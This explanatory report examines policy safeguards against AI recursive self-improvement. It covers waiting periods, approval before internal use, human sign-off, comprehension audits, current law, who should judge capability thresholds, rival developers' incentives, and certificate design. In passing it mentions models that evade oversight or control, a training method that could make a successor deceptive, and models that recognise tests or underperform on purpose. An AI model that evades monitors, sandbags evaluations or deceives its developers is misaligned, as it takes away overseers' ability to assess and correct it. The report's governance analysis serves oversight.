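| 60–90 day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

Postponing one training run does so little because research continues in the meantime. The company starts the run in January with better methods than it had in November, so it recovers most of the lost time. A waiting period, by contrast, affects every generation. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect of the six weeks, and the ranges around all these medians are wide.

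In Burtsev's model, a waiting period lengthens the delay τ between an improvement in AI and the better research that results, but leaves the reproduction number R unchanged, so it slows compounding gains without stopping them. In the earlier example, with R = 1.2 and a half-year delay, a laboratory's lead grew by 12.5% a year. Adding 14 days to the delay lowers that to about 12.2%, and adding 75 days lowers it to 10.8%.

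There are reasons to delay besides the effect on the arrival date. During the six weeks, Anthropic moved more people to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that over 100 staff were moving to safety work. If a threshold is meant to get safeguards ready in time, six weeks of that work may be worth much more than two or three days.

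None of this commits Anthropic to doing the same next time. Version 3.4 of its policy, still the current version on its website on 2 December, contains neither the delay nor the waiting period.

### Approval before internal use

Pausing public release is the weakest of these measures against self-improvement, because an unreleased model can still work on its successor. Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent serious incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved unreleased models. They add that if AI introduces a flaw into a training method, the next model may inherit it, and the flaw would then be hard to detect and expensive to remove.

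An alternative is to require approval before internal use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using it internally. The government could block either step. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

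Anthropic already conducts its own review before deploying a model internally, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), but it may inform the public later. If it determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis, and the model can do research during that time.

A law requiring approval before internal use must define what counts as a new model. A laboratory produces many intermediate versions during training, and its researchers may use some of them the same day. Reviewers could never keep up if every version needed approval, but requiring it only for finished models would let the laboratory do much of its research with unfinished ones. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it covers every incremental improvement, so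 a law limited to "significantly" better models would probably achieve less.

The waiting period also has to be long enough for a review. METR's time-horizon tests take at least one to two weeks, so 14 days might just cover one set of tests, with no time to investigate an unexpected result. Sixty days would allow a proper review.

### Human sign-off

A second safeguard would let AI do the research but require a person to approve the important decisions. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among leading scientists, calls for people to approve and take part whenever an AI system copies or improves itself.

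Sign-off works best for a few large decisions, such as starting a major training run, changing the monitoring software or giving a model new permissions. It can't cover everything. If agents propose 400 experiments a day and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the day's proposals take more than 33 hours to review.

Laboratories are moving the other way. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described the stages by which companies adopt AI. He placed Anthropic at the third stage, where people step in only for exceptions, and said it was heading for the fourth, where hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and Claude itself starts most of them.

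Even a careful reviewer may approve something without understanding it. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque computer system has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, researchers will find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI's endorsement of its successor. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well than those who did not, and on average were not significantly faster.

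### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues proposed "comprehension audits" in October 2026 to make approval meaningful. An auditor checks whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. If they don't, work on it stops until they do.

The auditors would work inside the laboratory for months, with access to its code, experiments and plans. They would choose contributions from the work in progress, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, some at random and others because it appears from the records that nobody looked at them closely. They would study each contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at too short notice for the team to learn it all beforehand.

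The meeting lasts perhaps ninety minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The team explains what the change does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the experiments showed. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer for them. No one has to know everything, as long as somebody can answer each important question. The auditors ask what the team understood when they accepted the work, so answers learned later don't count.

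The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for learning what is missing, or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal ones. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its right to release anything and must withdraw what it has already released. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Managers may not punish anyone for failing.

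Sampling keeps the cost down. If a share f of contributions would fail, and the auditors pick n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 25%, 17 audits a quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one case. With f = 5%, 17 audits give only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a laboratory that has largely lost track of its own work, but they could easily miss a single badly understood change.

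The main advantage of this idea is that nobody has to measure how capable the model is. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration and Anthropic found a doubling, but both could fail the same audit. A failed audit also automatically triggers a limit, while the companies' published metrics do not.

The audits would still miss a good deal. Auditors don't expect the team to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. A team could therefore pass because it fully understands its training method, yet not know that the method will make the next model deceptive. The evidence so far also covers only human review falling behind in open-source projects, not whether audits would help. A laboratory could test this with fairly little effort by auditing twenty recent contributions and counting how many its own staff can explain.

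### What the law requires

No law yet requires such an audit, or approval before a company lets a model work on its successor.

| Rule | Main requirement | Use inside the company | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report to the Commission | Lighter tests during development, full assessment before release | The code names it |
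| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | The company sends the state regular summaries of the risks | Not named, but a model that evades control is covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely follows California's | Largely follows California's | Not named |
| US executive order of 2026 | Voluntary government access before release | None | No requirement |

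Developers who sign the EU code agree to consider a model's ability to improve itself and to automate AI research, among many possible sources of systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are legally binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict it or have it withdrawn from the market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

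These powers are the strongest in any of the rules, but they apply mainly to models on the European market. The Act's preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. This exclusion might cover a model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, although lawyers could argue that research on the next product is essential to that product.

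California's law is weaker but covers more of what a company does internally. A large developer must explain in its framework how it handles catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Lawfare notes that provisions in both state laws apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These provisions therefore exempt small firms, but they could also miss a well-funded start-up that pursues self-improvement and sells nothing. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own published framework, but it can't decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

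The federal order lets companies show the government their top models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei wanted the order to go further and require tests for several risks, including automated research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". The law Anthropic has proposed would require every large developer to test for four risks, including automated research, and would let an agency act on the results.

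The main legal text that names self-improvement is a voluntary code, and its enforcers have the least power before release. The laws do cover loss of control, so it makes sense that OpenAI put self-improvement under "loss of control" in the framework it wrote for these rules.

### Who should make the finding

At present, the company decides. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. A risk report needs approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous.

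The policy has some protections against the company simply making the decision that suits it. At least 200 employees see each full report, staff can report violations anonymously, and the Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers and can ask for a review at any time. But outside review is compulsory only if the report is heavily redacted and the company has concluded that the model it covers is over the threshold. If the company wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold, it would not be required to undergo the review most likely to correct the mistake.

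| Who decides | Access | Independence | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete | Poor: it pays for its own finding | Best on its own models | Days |
| Invited reviewers | Whatever the company grants | Better, but they need to be invited back | High, but few people have it | Weeks to months |
| A public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Best towards the company, less so towards politicians | It would have to hire or license it | Slow without a deadline |

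The METR reviewers Anthropic invited saw far more than any regulator has, and they publicly disagreed with the company about whether it might have crossed the threshold in July. But METR's review appeared 83 days after the report it covered, and Anthropic controlled which evidence readers could see. Anthropic's policy now asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, which is better, though the company gave METR's staff about eleven weeks for the acceleration study.

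A public authority could demand the same evidence from several companies, which no invited reviewer can. Only such an authority could check whether gains are compounding across the industry when each company is below the threshold. It would have trouble hiring, because the people who understand frontier training mostly work for the companies and earn far more there. As one solution, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that governments license private organisations to check compliance. Amodei's outline would also allow licensed testers.

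Licensing is better at ensuring testers' expertise than their independence. If the developer chooses and pays its tester, a strict tester may lose customers to a lenient one. The authority could assign testers itself and pay them from a levy on all developers.

Lifland accepts that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers a government veto to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which an inspector can count. This is appealing when an estimate can fall as close to the limit as 1.97 is to 2. But a cap on computing power doesn't distinguish a well-guarded laboratory from a careless one, and it gradually becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

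The most workable arrangement is probably for the company to supply the data, evaluators inside the company to check them, and a public authority to decide by a fixed date whether the threshold has been crossed. The law would also have to settle what happens if the authority misses that date. Automatic approval would reward the company for sending late, disorganized evidence, while automatic refusal would give it a strong reason to help the authority finish on time.

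### What rivals do to the decision

If an authority or the company itself finds that a laboratory has crossed the threshold, the laboratory's managers will ask what their competitors are going to do. Conitzer analyses this as a game between two developers who each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that goes ahead gains a benefit of 1, but each project that goes ahead also causes an expected damage of r to each developer. The table gives one developer's result.

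| | Rival goes ahead | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Hold back | −r | 0 |

In both columns, going ahead is better by 1 − r, so if r is below 1, each developer goes ahead whatever the other does. If both go ahead, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is negative when r is above 1/2. When r is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each developer's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had held back. At r = 3/4, for example, both lose 1/2 when they could have had 0. If r is above 1, going ahead harms even the developer who does it, so neither should.

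All this assumes that two projects are twice as dangerous as one. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no risk, so the top left entry, where both developers go ahead, becomes 1 − r. At r = 3/2, a developer whose rival holds back does better to hold back too, which gives 0 instead of −1/2. If the rival goes ahead, the developer does better to go ahead as well, which gives −1/2 instead of −3/2. It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to go ahead, a situation game theorists call a Stag Hunt.

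Conitzer imagines a house with two flats that may be built of extremely flammable material. Neither tenant would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one is lighting candles anyway, the house will burn or not whatever the other tenant does, so the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer thinks people could reach this absurd position by habit, having started with very small candles.

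A second project probably adds some risk, but less than the first. If it adds a share s of the first project's risk, a developer whose rival has gone ahead should still hold back when s × r is greater than 1. At r = 3/2, that means holding back if the second project adds more than two thirds as much risk as the first. So "they will do it anyway" is a good argument for going ahead only if the developer's own project would add little danger, and the project's managers are not the best people to judge that.

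The two games need different remedies. In the Stag Hunt, a developer will hold back if it is confident that the other is doing the same, and trustworthy inspections could provide that confidence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that confidence makes no difference, because a developer still does better by going ahead. Somebody has to change the payoffs, and at r = 3/4 any penalty worth more than a quarter of the project's benefit would be enough. A fine of 3% of turnover may be too small if the prize is leadership of the industry, but the power to keep a model off the market is a much bigger threat.

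Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay are designed for something like a Stag Hunt. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably capable model can show the risks are contained, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. It will also delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Neither condition is likely to hold often. By Amodei's account, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and companies tell one another very little about their safeguards.

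The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's June proposal for a shared way to slow or stop frontier AI development. This would make such conditions easier to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions Anthropic's overall strategy. Amodei hopes that a leading company's good practices will spread to its rivals, but Mowshowitz argues that staying in the lead also makes the rivals race harder.

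Unlike the players in the game, real developers don't agree on r. One that puts it at 1/4 will go ahead whatever the others do, so an agreement may depend on persuading the most optimistic company. Real self-improvement also doesn't start with a single decision, but Conitzer observes that people could create a clear decision point by defining a red line, which a threshold shared by several companies would provide.

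### What a certificate could state

Anthropic and OpenAI already hold accredited certificates for their AI work under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which means an auditor has confirmed that they have processes for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues note that the standard doesn't cover whether staff understand what they build. It also doesn't cover whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

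A certificate for self-improvement would have to be more specific, and its issuer could not responsibly declare a model safe. The outline below is for a hypothetical certificate for a laboratory that wants to use a new model in its own research.

| Part | What the certificate could state |
|---|---|
| Object | One version of the weights, with its scaffold, its monitor and the laboratory's procedures for using it |
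| Finding | The chance that the threshold has been crossed, with the baseline, the index and the method |
| Basis | What the evaluators saw, what the company withheld, and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities |
| Permitted uses | Experiments up to a set size, with no access to the monitoring code |
| Decisions reserved for people | Large training runs, new permissions and internal use of a successor |
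| Permitted changes | Small updates that pass fixed tests, each compared with the original version |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or when a more capable model replaces this one, whichever comes first |

The finding should give the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, because a verdict of "not crossed", like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", doesn't show how close the decision was. If that probability were 40%, an authority could still allow the model to run small experiments but refuse to let it plan a large training run.

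A certificate needs a short expiry date even though the model's weights don't change, because people find better scaffolds and the laboratory automates more of its work. At the current doubling time of about 110 days, the length of task that the best models can finish grows by a factor of 1.8 in 90 days and 3.1 in six months. A six-month certificate would therefore come to rely on an outdated comparison between the model and the field.

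Some events should void it at once:

- someone steals the weights, or the laboratory finds that it can't account for every copy
- a new scaffold or a larger token budget pushes a test score past a stated limit
- the laboratory changes the monitor, or gives the model a permission that the certificate doesn't list
- evaluators find that the model recognised their tests or underperformed on purpose
- the team responsible for an important part of the system fails a comprehension audit
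- the company stops giving the evaluators the access it promised

The company would usually be the first to know of these events, so the law would have to punish it for not reporting them. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield a developer from liability for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care. Holding a certificate shouldn't either, because a company shielded from liability would have less reason to look for dangers that the evaluators had missed.

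When a model's certificate lapses, the laboratory could return to the last model with a valid certificate while the evaluators investigate, which means keeping that older model ready to run. The research the newer model had already produced would need a separate decision, because switching the model off doesn't remove the code it wrote from the laboratory's systems or keep its ideas out of the next training run.
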